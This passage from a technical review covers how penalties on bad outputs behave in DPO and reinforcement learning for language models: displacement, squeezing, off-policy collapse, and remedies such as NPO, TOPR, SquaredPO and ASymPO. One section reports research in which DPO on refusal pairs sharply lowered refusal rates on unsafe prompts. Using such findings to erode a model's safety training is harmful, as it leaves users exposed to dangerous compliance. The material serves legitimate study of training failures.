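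For longer responses, the derivation yields a measure of similarity called the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. It sums the model's internal states over each response, takes the inner product of the two sums, and subtracts the squared length of the preferred response's sum. To test the score, Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in two public preference datasets by it, took groups of 512 pairs from five points in each ranking, and trained a fresh copy of the model on each group. On the dataset they report in most detail, ranking the groups by score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by how far the probability of the preferred responses fell. Training on high-scoring pairs made preferred responses much less likely, while training on low-scoring pairs made them more likely. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict these changes.

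The raw score partly measures length, because internal states for different responses nearly always have a positive inner product, so high-scoring pairs often have a long rejected response and a short preferred one. Razin and colleagues corrected for this when they later used the score to filter data.

Tuan and Wang give a related reason, which involves a token that appears in both responses. Suppose it has a probability of 0.9 in the preferred response and 0.6 in the rejected one, and that a parameter change moves both probabilities by the same amount. The loss pushes up in proportion to 1/0.9 and down in proportion to 1/0.6, which is larger, so the token becomes less likely in both. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) suggests another possible cause, "semantic spillover", in which an update affects responses with related meanings. In its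 experiments, a single training step on one pair worked as intended and barely affected an unrelated response.

Part of the fall in the preferred response's probability may also be unavoidable. Developers often fine-tune a model on the preferred responses and then use the result as both the starting point and the reference copy, so those responses are roughly what the reference copy would write. The average log-probability of responses sampled from the original model can only fall when the model's probabilities change. For example, if a model gives two responses equal probability and training changes the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, the average change in log-probability is −0.51. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) traces the decline to the choice of reference model, and *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarizes a similar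 argument that DPO inevitably lowers the preferred response's probability. This can't be the whole explanation, because Razin and colleagues got similar results from models that had skipped the initial fine-tuning.

### Training a model to refuse, and getting fewer refusals

Razin and colleagues then tested whether displacement could undo safety training. They took two models that already refused most unsafe requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and had each write two responses to every unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench benchmark. A judge model marked which responses were refusals. If only one response in a pair was a refusal, it was labeled as preferred; otherwise, a reward model chose between them. The researchers trained each model with DPO on 85% of its pairs and kept the rest for testing.

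The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT, with similar drops on the test prompts. The researchers trained both models only to refuse, with no competing goal such as helpfulness.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. Training on these pairs rewarded one refusal and penalized another, much as the earlier test did with "No" and "Never", and the probability went to responses that complied with the request. Breaking ties at random gave similar results.

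This is a serious failure of DPO, but only an indirect test of penalizing bad outputs, because most of the penalties fell on refusals, which the developers wanted. The researchers also trained models separately on pairs of two refusals and pairs of two non-refusals, and refusal rates dropped in both cases. The non-refusal pairs are also an indirect test, because each pair rewards one bad response while penalizing another. The experiment does show that a loss based on relative preference can make a model worse at the behaviour the preferences describe.

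Displacement is often harmless. Razin and colleagues note that DPO usually makes models better at following instructions, and the studies of toxic text found that DPO cut toxicity by about half. Displacement does more harm when few responses are acceptable. According to *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026), several earlier studies found that DPO tends to reduce performance in mathematics and reasoning, where few responses are correct and probability taken from one of them is unlikely to go to another.

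### Probability squeezed into the likeliest responses

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, studied where the probability taken from a bad response goes. They trained small Pythia and Qwen models on 5,000 preference pairs, first with ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred responses and then with DPO on both. For 500 of the prompts, they also tracked responses that never appeared in training, including paraphrases of each member of the pair, answers to other questions and random sentences. During DPO, every kind of response they tracked became less likely.

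Researchers found that the probability went to the model's most likely continuations. At each position in a preferred response, they took the token to which the model gave the highest probability. The average log-probability of this sequence rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. During ordinary fine-tuning, the log-probability of the preferred responses had risen less, from −130 to −90.

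Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect and prove that it occurs in a simple classifier. The four-answer example shows why. For a small penalty on answer r, the log-probability of any other answer v changes in proportion to

p(v) + p(r) − S

where S is the sum of the squares of all the answers' probabilities. In the example, A and B are right, with probabilities 0.30 and 0.10, C and D are wrong, with 0.50 and 0.10, and S is 0.36. A penalty on C makes every other answer more likely, because p(C) alone exceeds 0.36. A penalty on D gives B a change of 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.36 = −0.16 and C a change of +0.24. This is why penalizing the rare mistake D mostly benefited C, the common one.

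The effect is stronger when one option dominates, as often happens at a single position in a trained model's response. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.90 and a hundred others have 0.001 each, so S is about 0.81. Penalizing one of the hundred lowers its log-probability by about 1.81 units. It also lowers the log-probability of each of the other 99 by about 0.81, even though they weren't penalized, and only the dominant token becomes more likely.

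In a DPO pair, the reward for the preferred response cancels these side effects only up to the point where the two responses first differ. After that, the preferred and rejected tokens follow different text, so the reward and the penalty act on separate predictions and can offset each other only through shared parameters.

Fixed datasets make squeezing more likely because another model or a person usually wrote the rejected responses, and the model being trained would seldom produce them. Training then penalizes tokens that are already unlikely. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this is one reason DPO works better on responses sampled from the model itself, and that squeezing contributes to the repeated phrases some models produce after long preference training.

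Later papers reach the same conclusion about where the probability goes. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that a DPO step can move probability to other responses that nobody preferred, particularly those that were already likely. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) finds the same effect in models that process images as well as text and traces it to "easy negatives", rejected responses that are too obviously bad to teach much. It argues that the problem is the unregulated penalty on these responses, not preference optimization itself.

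### The same redistribution in reinforcement learning

Zhu and colleagues see this redistribution as a strength because it favours answers to which the model already gives high probability. The squeezing that Ren and Sutherland describe follows from the same arithmetic. The outcomes differ because the penalties apply to different responses and the most likely alternatives differ in quality.

Redistribution helps when the penalized response is common and the model's most likely alternative is usually right, as when C is penalized. A model that already solves 63% of its mathematics problems will often meet both conditions. Redistribution does harm when the penalized response is rare, or when the most likely alternative is a common mistake, a stock phrase or compliance with a dangerous request.

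This also explains why penalties affected variety differently in two studies. Zhu and colleagues mostly penalized responses that the model often wrote, and found that the penalties kept entropy high. In Ren and Sutherland's study, the penalties fell on text that the model would seldom write, and DPO concentrated probability on a few continuations.

On-policy training can also correct the model when a penalty moves probability to a different wrong answer. Once the model starts to write that answer, the checking program marks it wrong and the next update penalizes it. A fixed set of pairs provides no such correction. Razin and colleagues collected their refusal data from the models themselves, but only once, before training, so when the models began to comply with unsafe requests, no new example penalized those responses.

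Squeezing can still happen when outputs are sampled from the current model. A wrong solution of 300 tokens will include some unlikely tokens, and penalizing them can squeeze probability at those points in the text. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis of squeezing to GRPO and defines a score to identify harmful tokens before each update.

### What the remedies add

The simplest remedies change the loss. DPO-Positive, an early variant, adds a penalty when the preferred response's probability falls below its value in the reference copy. Other variants add a likelihood loss, −log p(w), which rewards the preferred response regardless of what happens to the rejected one. The table applies simplified versions of both to the earlier example. In the DPO-Positive column, the penalty is the size of any fall in the preferred response's log-probability.

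| Outcome | DPO loss | With a penalty for falling | With a likelihood term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.61 |
| Both fall | 0.13 | 1.13 | 2.04 |
| Preferred stays, rejected falls | 0.13 | 0.13 | 1.04 |
| Preferred rises, rejected falls | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.40 |

Either addition makes the first outcome worse than the start, so training would no longer favour it. But the penalty for falling is zero whether the preferred response stays at 0.40 or rises to 0.76, so the rejected response's probability can still go entirely to unmarked responses. *Rethinking DPO* similarly argues that DPO-Positive acts only below the reference level and otherwise shares DPO's flaw. Only the likelihood term favours the outcome in which the preferred response gains, because it rewards that response directly. This supports the view that penalties need to be paired with a reward, at least when the data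 mark only two responses out of a vast number.

In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues compared the likelihood term with filtering, which kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores. Both methods prevented the drop in refusal rates, but filtering raised them more. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but beyond that refusal rates fell again. The filter mostly removed pairs in which both responses were refusals or both were not, so a developer with reliable labels might do nearly as well by dropping those pairs directly. DPO on a separate set of responses, written by many models and labelled by people, caused no displacement.

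Filtering for dissimilar pairs could conflict with the findings on squeezing, because a rejected response that differs greatly from the preferred one may also be one the model would never write. This was not a problem in the refusal data, where the model had written both responses. Together, the results support using pairs that differ clearly in meaning and whose rejected response the model is likely to write.

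Ren and Sutherland's remedy is to make the rejected responses more likely before penalizing them. They fine-tuned a model on both the preferred and the rejected responses, then ran DPO as usual. This weakened the squeezing. Before DPO, ChatGPT and Claude, acting as judges, slightly favoured the ordinary model. After four passes of DPO, the new version won 69% of comparisons according to ChatGPT and 60% according to Claude. The method suits data in which the rejected responses are merely less good than the preferred ones. It would be a poor choice for dangerous text, because it first teaches the model to produce what the developers want to suppress.

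*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* takes the more direct approach of weakening the penalty on the rejected response and reports that this markedly reduces squeezing.

The most detailed recent test comes from Pipano and colleagues, who replaced the part of DPO that holds the model near its reference copy. They prove that if some response outside the dataset earns at least as high a reward as those inside it, the DPO loss allows a set of solutions in which every response in the dataset falls to 37% of its original probability or less. The fall from 0.40 to 0.15 in the example is about this large. The replacement, SquaredPO, divides β by p/q separately for each response. A preferred response that has fallen to 37% of its original probability therefore gets a β 2.7 times as large, which is meant to raise its probability again.

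Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained to summarize Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared the summaries from each trained version with the original model's. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each version won. χPO is an earlier variant of DPO.

| Passes through the data | SquaredPO | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8 | 51.2 | 51.8 |
| 2 | 50.6 | 48.9 | 45.0 |
| 4 | 51.0 | 48.3 | 34.7 |

Further training made the model much worse under DPO but not under SquaredPO. Under DPO, 99.6% of the preferred responses that lost probability in the first pass kept losing it in each of the next three, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. SquaredPO still made preferred responses less likely, but by less than DPO did.

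SquaredPO's score never rose much above 50%, so it prevented harm in this test without clearly improving on the untrained model. Its stability may also come partly from a loss that levels off sooner. In the outcome where both responses become less likely, the bracket in the loss would be about 58 under SquaredPO and 2 under DPO, and a larger bracket means the loss pushes less in later steps. Pipano and colleagues used a β of 0.01, a standard setting for DPO, at which DPO's loss levels off very slowly. They did not compare SquaredPO with filtering or with a likelihood term.

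## How hard a penalty keeps pushing, and when training collapses

Once penalties have cut a bad answer's probability from 50% to 1%, further penalties can reduce it by at most one more percentage point. Some losses push less as the bad output becomes rarer, but the log-probability penalty, which most reinforcement-learning methods use, does not. On data that was not freshly sampled from the model, this penalty can keep changing the model until the model no longer works.

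### Three penalties on the same token

Let p be the probability of an unwanted token. How far one penalty lowers the token's logit depends on the loss. Minimizing p gives a push of p(1 − p), the derivative of a softmax probability with respect to its own logit. The unlikelihood loss, −log(1 − p), divides this by 1 − p, so the push is p. Minimizing log p divides it by p instead, so the push is 1 − p.

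| Probability of the token | Minimize p | Unlikelihood loss | Minimize log p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

All three lower the token's probability, but only the log-probability penalty still pushes at nearly full strength once the token is rare. The difference becomes very large over a long run. Suppose the token has one competitor, both start at probability 0.5, and training takes many tiny steps. The amount of training is the number of steps multiplied by the step size.

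| Amount of training | Minimize p | Unlikelihood loss | Minimize log p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6% | 5% | about 6 in a billion |
| 100 | 0.5% | 0.5% | less than 1 in 10^86 |

This would do no harm if each logit were a separate number, since a token with a probability of six in a billion is almost never sampled anyway. But in a language model, the logit can fall that far only if shared parameters change a lot, and those parameters also produce the logits of every other token. Le Roux and colleagues describe the result as a destructive force on the parameters, which drives logits towards minus infinity and eventually makes the output degenerate.

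### Why fresh samples hide the problem

In on-policy training, the model produces the token with probability p, and each time it does, the penalty pushes with strength 1 − p. The average push per sample is therefore p(1 − p), the same as for minimizing p directly. In 1,000 samples, a token with a probability of 1% appears about ten times, and the pushes add up to about 9.9.

With a fixed dataset, the total push doesn't shrink as the token becomes rare in the model's own output. If the token fills 300 of 1,000 places in the data, the pushes still add up to 297 on every pass.

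Le Roux and colleagues had Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, write 16 solutions to each of 7,473 grade-school math problems from the GSM8K dataset. They then trained it for one pass over this fixed set, with a reward of +1 for each correct solution, −1 for each wrong one, and no baseline. Test accuracy rose and then collapsed. By the end, most of the model's solutions to test problems no longer contained the phrase "The answer is", which the checking program needed to find an answer.

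Few large training runs are fully on-policy. A program may need minutes or hours to grade a response to a coding task, so to avoid leaving hardware idle, developers often generate responses on one set of machines while another set updates the model. The model then trains on responses that an older version wrote. The older that version, the more closely the run resembles training on a fixed dataset.

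### Unlikelihood training and its descendants

The unlikelihood loss avoids this problem because its push weakens as the penalized token becomes less likely. Welleck and colleagues introduced it to reduce repetition, and reported that their models repeated themselves less when continuing new text and predicted ordinary text about as well as before. In *Don't Say That!*, Li, Roller and colleagues (2020) applied the same loss to chatbots that contradict themselves. They took pairs of sentences that people had labelled as contradictory, penalized the contradicting reply, and found that the trained model preferred the consistent reply more often.

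*The CRINGE Loss* (Adolphs, Gao and colleagues, 2022) also chooses where the lost probability should go. For each unwanted token, the loss samples another token from the model's few most likely ones and trains the model to prefer it. If the sampled token has probability a and the unwanted token has probability p, the loss raises the sampled token's logit and lowers the unwanted token's logit by p/(p + a). With a at 0.5 and p at 0.01, that is only 0.02, so this push also fades as the unwanted token becomes unlikely. Because the sampled token comes from the model itself, it may be no better than the one it replaces.

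The unlikelihood loss has the opposite weakness to the log-probability penalty, because it pushes hardest on tokens the model is confident about. Tuan and Wang show why this matters when a good and a bad example share words. If a common word has a probability of 0.9 in both, the good example raises its logit by 0.10 and the unlikelihood loss on the bad example lowers it by 0.90, for a net fall of 0.80. The log-probability penalty would lower it by 0.10, canceling the reward. Tuan and Wang give this as one reason language breaks easily after unlikelihood training, though the damage depends on how much of the penalized text is ordinary wording.

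They also tested these losses on CausalDialogue, a dataset whose good and bad examples contain the same reply and differ only in the preceding conversation. DPO learned almost nothing, because its two pushes nearly cancelled. Unlikelihood training widened the gap between the reply's probabilities in the two conversations, but the model predicted the good examples less well than after ordinary fine-tuning. A loss called ExMATE, which minimizes a probability instead of its logarithm, improved both the gap and the predictions. This fits the first column of the table, where the push is gentle at both ends. The improvements were small. For models trained on a second dataset of conversations, GPT-4 preferred ExMATE's replies to DPO's in 47% of cases and DPO's in 40%.

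After unlikelihood training penalized a model for repeating particular words, the model also repeated other words less in passages outside its training set. But the tests measured the same fault the training penalized, and the training also rewarded good text, so we can't tell from the results how much the penalty contributed by itself.

### Shrinking the penalty as the response becomes rare

Several methods keep the log-probability penalty because it barely changes wording the model is confident in and works on whole responses. They multiply it by a weight that falls as the penalized response becomes less likely.

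Negative preference optimization comes from machine unlearning, where developers try to remove particular knowledge from a trained model. The standard method was to minimize the log-probability of the unwanted text, and it often ruined the model. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, took the DPO loss and dropped its preferred response. If r is the penalized response's probability divided by its probability under the frozen reference copy, the gradient is the ordinary log-probability penalty multiplied by

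2r^β / (1 + r^β)

The weight starts at 1 and approaches zero as r does. Zhang and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, that the model moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly than under the plain penalty. On a benchmark for forgetting facts about invented authors, their methods gave reasonable results when the task was to forget half the training data, while earlier methods struggled to forget even a tenth.

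Le Roux and colleagues' method, Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE (TOPR), weights each penalty by the response's current probability divided by its probability when the data were collected, capped at 1. Rewards always have a weight of 1, so a correct response that has become unlikely still gets a strong push and can become likely again. The table compares these weights with the plain penalty.

| Response's probability relative to the start | Plain penalty | TOPR | Negative preference optimization, β = 1 | The same, β = 0.1 |
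|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.77 |

A long response reaches the bottom row quickly. If each token in a 300-token response becomes 1.5% less likely, the response falls to about 1% of its original probability. TOPR then applies almost none of the penalty, while negative preference optimization with β at 0.1 still applies three quarters of it.

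On the GSM8K data, TOPR kept improving where training with the plain penalty collapsed. Le Roux and colleagues also trained a model on the right solutions alone, and that training was stable but gave substantially lower accuracy than TOPR. Most of TOPR's advantage came from problems that the model trained only on right solutions rarely or never solved, so TOPR's model learned something from the wrong solutions that it didn't learn from the right ones.

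Le Roux and colleagues found the highest accuracy when right solutions carried only 10% to 20% of the total weight. They controlled this share by varying the baseline, which changes how much each kind of response counts. In a dataset that is half right and half wrong, a baseline of 0.6 gives right solutions a weight of 0.4 and wrong ones −1.6, so the right ones carry 20%. Accuracy dropped markedly once their share passed 50%. In a later experiment, they kept one right solution per problem and filled the rest of the batch with wrong ones. GSM8K accuracy reached 79.6%, compared with 75.4% for ordinary sampling.

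Their results also show that other safeguards can hide an unstable penalty. With the full, uncapped ratio, the model did as well as it did with TOPR, because a standard setting limited the size of every update. They then raised that limit a hundredfold and increased the share of wrong solutions to 60%. Without the cap, 31% of the model's outputs were bad by the end, compared with 12% before training. Results with TOPR also got worse, but the model was still better than the original.

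### Holding the model near an anchor

Developers can counterbalance the penalty instead of weakening it. *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both* (Abdolmaleki et al., 2025) penalizes the log-probability of bad responses and adds a term that rewards the model for continuing to produce what its reference copy would. The paper shows that a model can learn from bad examples alone if this term is strong enough.

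We can make "strong enough" precise with the four-answer example. The reference copy gives the right answers, A and B, probabilities of 0.30 and 0.10, and the wrong answers, C and D, probabilities of 0.50 and 0.10. Suppose the data contain only penalties on C, with a total weight of 1, and the anchor has weight β. The logits stop moving when each answer's probability is proportional to β times its reference probability, with 1 subtracted for C.

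| Anchor weight β | A (right) | B (right) | C (wrong) | D (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 2.5 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| below 2 | no stable point | | | |

A strong anchor makes training stable, but the model still gives C a third of the time. If the anchor's weight is below 2, the penalty on C outweighs the anchor, and C's logit keeps falling indefinitely. A also gains no more than its share of the probability that C loses, so the method removes a bad answer without teaching the model which of the others is good.

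Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, get a similar effect by changing only the baseline. In off-policy training, a lower baseline pulls the model towards whatever produced the responses, so it acts as the same anchor, but to an older copy of the model. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) and *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) both interpret the method this way. Arnal and colleagues presented it instead as a way to emphasize successes over failures, reasoning that a model learns little from another model's mistakes because it might not make them itself.

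Arnal and colleagues prove where this training ends up when each answer has its own logit. The table applies their formula to the four answers. Rewards are 1 and 0, and all samples are drawn from the starting probabilities, so the average reward is 0.4.

| Baseline | A (right) | B (right) | C (wrong) | D (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| 0 (reward-only) | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
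| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As the baseline rises, the model keeps fewer answers and drops B even though B is right. At a baseline of 0.4 or higher, the total weight on penalties matches or exceeds that on rewards. Nothing then keeps the logits stable, and the trained model is no longer guaranteed to do at least as well as the old one.

Penalty-only training, with a baseline of 1, can settle on a wrong answer. Suppose the current model answers C 95% of the time, but the data still reflect the old probabilities of 50% for C and 10% for D. The penalties on C lower its logit by only 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, because a log-probability penalty is weak when the model is confident in the answer. The penalties on D raise C's logit by 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095. C's logit rises overall, and by more than any other answer's, so the model becomes more certain of its mistake. Fresh samples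 would prevent this, since C would then make up 95% of the data and D almost none.

Arnal and colleagues found the same sudden change in a simulated choice among 100 options with random rewards. As soon as the baseline reached the average reward, about 0.54, the learner settled on a single option. It did not recover over forty rounds of fresh sampling, because it no longer tried any other option.

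They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH, sampling eight responses per problem and refreshing the older copy every 250 steps. With the usual baseline, the group's average reward, training collapsed in all seven runs. Setting the baseline 0.1 lower made training more stable. With rewards of +1 and −1 and four right responses out of eight, this only moves the weights from +1 and −1 to +1.1 and −0.9. When all eight responses are wrong, each gets a weight of +0.1, so the method slightly rewards wrong answers on problems the model can't solve. This fits the idea that positive weights act as an anchor better than the idea that they teach the model from its successes.

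In an independent comparison, *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base on older responses with a lowered baseline and reports an average accuracy of 48.4% over seven mathematics tests, compared with 46.4% for GRPO. The model trained this way scored higher than GRPO on four of the tests, including 79.2% versus 70.2% on a set of 500 MATH problems, but lower on all three sets of contest problems from AMC and AIME.

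Arnal and colleagues conclude that off-policy training should favour rewards, while Le Roux and colleagues got their best results from data that were mostly wrong. The disagreement comes largely from the cap that Le Roux and colleagues use, which weakens penalties only on rare responses and so lets a developer use many more penalties. Arnal and colleagues don't correct for stale responses, so their only protection is to weaken all penalties.

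### When stale mistakes take over the update

*ASymPO* (Liu, Yao et al., 2026) studied the same failure in a setup where one set of machines writes responses while another trains the model. GRPO's clipping needs the probability each token had when it was generated. Storing and transmitting these probabilities complicates the system, so the paper examined whether training could work without them.

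Subtracting the group's average reward makes the weights on right and wrong responses add up to zero. Liu and colleagues point out that the loss multiplies each weight by the response's average negative log-probability, which they call its scale and which can differ between responses. Suppose two of four responses are right, and right responses get a weight of +0.5 and wrong ones −0.5. If every response has a scale of 0.3, their contributions to the loss cancel. If an older model wrote the wrong responses and their scale is now 3, they contribute ten times as much as the right ones.

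The gradient, which changes the model, is less lopsided than the loss. A token with a negative log-probability of 0.3 has a probability of 0.74 and gets a push of 0.26, while a token at 3 has a probability of 0.05 and gets a push of 0.95. The push from wrong responses is still almost four times as strong, and the imbalance grows as training makes those responses rarer.

The researchers tried two remedies. One multiplies every penalty by 0.2. The other, Asymmetric-Scale Policy Optimization (ASymPO), divides each response's update by its current scale. In the example, ASymPO changes the pushes to 0.86 for right responses and 0.32 for wrong ones. The researchers trained three small models on 4,000 MATH problems and reported average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

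| Method | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | collapsed | collapsed | collapsed |
| GRPO, with stored probabilities | 37.45 | 30.84 | 45.52 |
| Penalties multiplied by 0.2 | 36.41 | 29.61 | 45.45 |
| ASymPO | 36.98 | 31.70 | 45.07 |

Both remedies prevented the collapse, but neither clearly beat GRPO. The fixed factor did nearly as well as ASymPO, so most of the benefit may come from weakening the penalties, whatever the method. Liu and colleagues say that removing the penalties entirely performs poorly, but they give no scores.

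ASymPO also slows the runaway penalty without stopping it. A token with a probability of one in a million has a scale of about 14, so dividing by the scale reduces the push on it to about 0.07. The push keeps shrinking as the token becomes less likely, but it never reaches zero. ASymPO makes rewards stronger for responses that are already nearly certain. If every token in a correct response has a probability of 0.99, the scale is 0.01, and the push on each token rises from 0.01 to about 1. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their correction is a heuristic and that it doesn't limit how far the model can drift from the one that wrote the responses.

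### Penalties in a large training run

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on two open models from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, describes how rewards and penalties were balanced at full scale, which few developers do. The larger model has about a trillion parameters, and its reinforcement learning cost $2.6 million. Each step used 16 responses to each of 1,568 prompts, mostly coding tasks, and the responses could come from a version of the model up to four updates old.

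Several parts of the design limit penalties. Training skips prompts on which every response passed or every response failed, so a task beyond the model's ability produces no penalties. It also ignores any penalized token whose probability has changed by more than a set factor, initially five, since the model wrote it. This works like TOPR's cap, but it is a cutoff, so a token that has become less than a fifth as likely gets no penalty. Xiaomi adjusts these limits during the run, separately for rewards and penalties, depending on the model's entropy.

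The other measures concern the balance between total reward and total penalty. A grading model ranks the passing solutions to many of the coding tasks, and training gives less reward to the poorer ones. If 8 of 16 responses pass, their rewards add up to 4 and the penalties to −4. Halving the reward for four of the passing responses would reduce the rewards' total to 3, so the method scales all eight rewards up by a third to bring it back to 4. It caps this scaling to avoid extreme rewards. Xiaomi calls the scaling a safeguard against excessive entropy growth.

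A similar rule covers faulty tool calls and formatting errors. In failed responses, it raises the penalty on the tokens at fault and lowers it on all the others to compensate. If 100 of 1,000 equally weighted tokens are faulty and their penalty triples, the penalty on the other 900 drops to 78% of its original size. Xiaomi says the aim is to limit "excess negative optimization pressure that can drive uncontrolled entropy growth".

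This is good evidence of what developers of a large model worried about, but weaker evidence that penalties cause the problem. Xiaomi compared training with and without the grading model and found that, without it, responses quickly grew longer and gains became hard to sustain. But removing the grading model changes both which solutions earn more reward and the balance between rewards and penalties, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of excess penalties.

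Xiaomi was concerned that entropy would rise, but Arnal and colleagues found that it fell as their models collapsed. Whether entropy rises or falls probably depends on how old the responses are, since penalizing text that the model still writes tends to raise entropy, while penalizing text that it has stopped writing tends to lower it. Xiaomi's responses were at most four updates old, while Arnal and colleagues' were up to 250 steps old.

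### Broad effects without broad learning

Collapse shows that penalties affect much more than the outputs they are applied to. Llama 3 8B stopped giving readable answers to test problems outside its training data, and in Arnal and colleagues' runs test accuracy collapsed together with training accuracy. The penalized solutions in the GSM8K data contained a lot of ordinary wording, including the phrase that the model later stopped using, so part of the damage may have come from penalizing language that right and wrong solutions share.

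So a penalty can change a model's behaviour on many prompts without teaching it anything that generalizes. Its useful effect runs out as the bad output becomes rare, but a log-probability penalty on stale data keeps changing the model past that point. A change in behaviour on new prompts is evidence of learning only if the new behaviour is better. A falling rate of bad outputs doesn't show that, because a model that writes nonsense also gives fewer harmful answers.

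Early results can mislead for the same reason. Llama 3 8B improved before it collapsed, Liu and colleagues' uncorrected runs earned high rewards until late in training, and Arnal and colleagues' Llama model, at the usual baseline, broke down only at the end of the run. A shorter experiment would have recorded a gain each time. Fresh samples make collapse less likely but don't rule it out, since Zhu and colleagues' penalty-only training declined after hundreds of steps and Qwen3-8B-Base has produced garbled output under penalties alone.

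## What the model must already be able to do

A penalty mostly raises the probability of answers that were already likely, so it barely helps when the right answer is one of many unlikely ones.

Suppose a model gives each of 100 answers to a puzzle a probability of 1%, and only one answer is right. Rewarding the right answer once, with a step of size 1 on the logits, raises its probability to 2.7%. Penalizing one wrong answer raises it to 1.006%. But the model gives wrong answers 99 times as often, and if each wrong answer came up exactly once, the 99 penalties would add up to the same change as the single reward. Random samples are less even. In 99 wrong responses, about 36 of the wrong answers never appear, and each of those gains as much from the penalties as the right answer does. The right answer reaches only about 1.9%, and the penalties do nothing to separate it from the other 36.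 (These figures add up the pushes without updating the probabilities in between.)

### Mathematics and logic puzzles

*Mirage or Method?* tested how much the success of penalties depends on what a model can already do. The researchers suspected that several surprising results in reinforcement learning, including the success of penalty-only training, appeared because most experiments used Qwen models on mathematics, which those models already do well. They measured a model's existing ability at a task by its Pass@k before training.

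The researchers compared Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Some runs used mathematics problems, and others used easy puzzles from SynLogic, a synthetic collection of 35 types of logic puzzle. Each run lasted 300 steps and used DAPO, a refinement of GRPO that allows larger updates on rewarded tokens and skips problems on which every response received the same mark. The researchers deleted the wrong responses for reward-only training and the right ones for penalty-only training, and left the other settings unchanged.

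The table gives percent accuracy on MATH500 (500 test problems from MATH), SynLogic, and the logic and cipher parts of KOR-Bench, a test of reasoning with unfamiliar rules. In the "random marks" runs, the marks did not depend on whether a response was right.

| Model | Training | MATH500 | SynLogic | KOR logic | KOR cipher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 40.8 | 1.5 | 8.0 | 4.8 |
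| Qwen2.5-7B | Right and wrong | 71.0 | 42.6 | 46.4 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reward-only | 70.3 | 24.8 | 31.2 | 11.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Penalty-only | 68.7 | 1.5 | 6.8 | 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Random marks | 57.5 | 10.2 | 6.8 | 3.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 32.5 | 0.8 | 28.8 | 8.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Right and wrong | 38.6 | 21.0 | 34.4 | 11.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reward-only | 35.7 | 13.0 | 34.4 | 10.8 |
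| Llama-3.1-8B | Penalty-only | 36.9 | 0.0 | 28.0 | 5.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Random marks | 26.8 | 0.0 | 23.6 | 4.4 |

On MATH500, penalty-only training gave Qwen 92% of the improvement it got from rewards and penalties together. On SynLogic, penalty-only training gave none of the combined improvement, while reward-only training gave more than half. Llama shows the same gap on logic. The researchers conclude that penalties alone work when the model is already good at the task, but rewards alone are more robust when it isn't.

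Llama's mathematics results fit this conclusion less well. The researchers class Llama as weak at mathematics, but penalty-only training raised its MATH500 score by 4.4 points, compared with 3.2 for reward-only training and 6.1 for training with both. Before training, Llama could solve a third of the MATH500 problems but almost none of the SynLogic puzzles. Penalties seem to work when a model starts with modest ability, but not when it starts with almost none.

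Qwen's success on mathematics is also weaker evidence for penalties than it seems, because much of the improvement may not depend on learning which answers were wrong. Random marks raised its MATH500 score by 16.7 points, more than half the gain from correct marks. In separate runs, it reached 69.4 when the researchers gave it no answer key and rewarded responses that agreed with the majority, and 70.8 when they trained it only to lower its entropy. Both scores are higher than the 68.7 from penalty-only training.

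Part of Qwen2.5-7B's improvement may come from a change of style. The model often solved problems by writing code, and a measure of code use on MATH500 fell from 89.1 to 12.4 after training with correct marks. Qwen may also have seen the test problems in pretraining. Given the first 60% of a MATH500 problem, it completed the rest word for word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for Llama. The researchers doubt that this explains their results, because crude signals also helped both models on a part of KOR-Bench that neither could reproduce from memory. Qwen's MATH500 scores could still be somewhat inflated.

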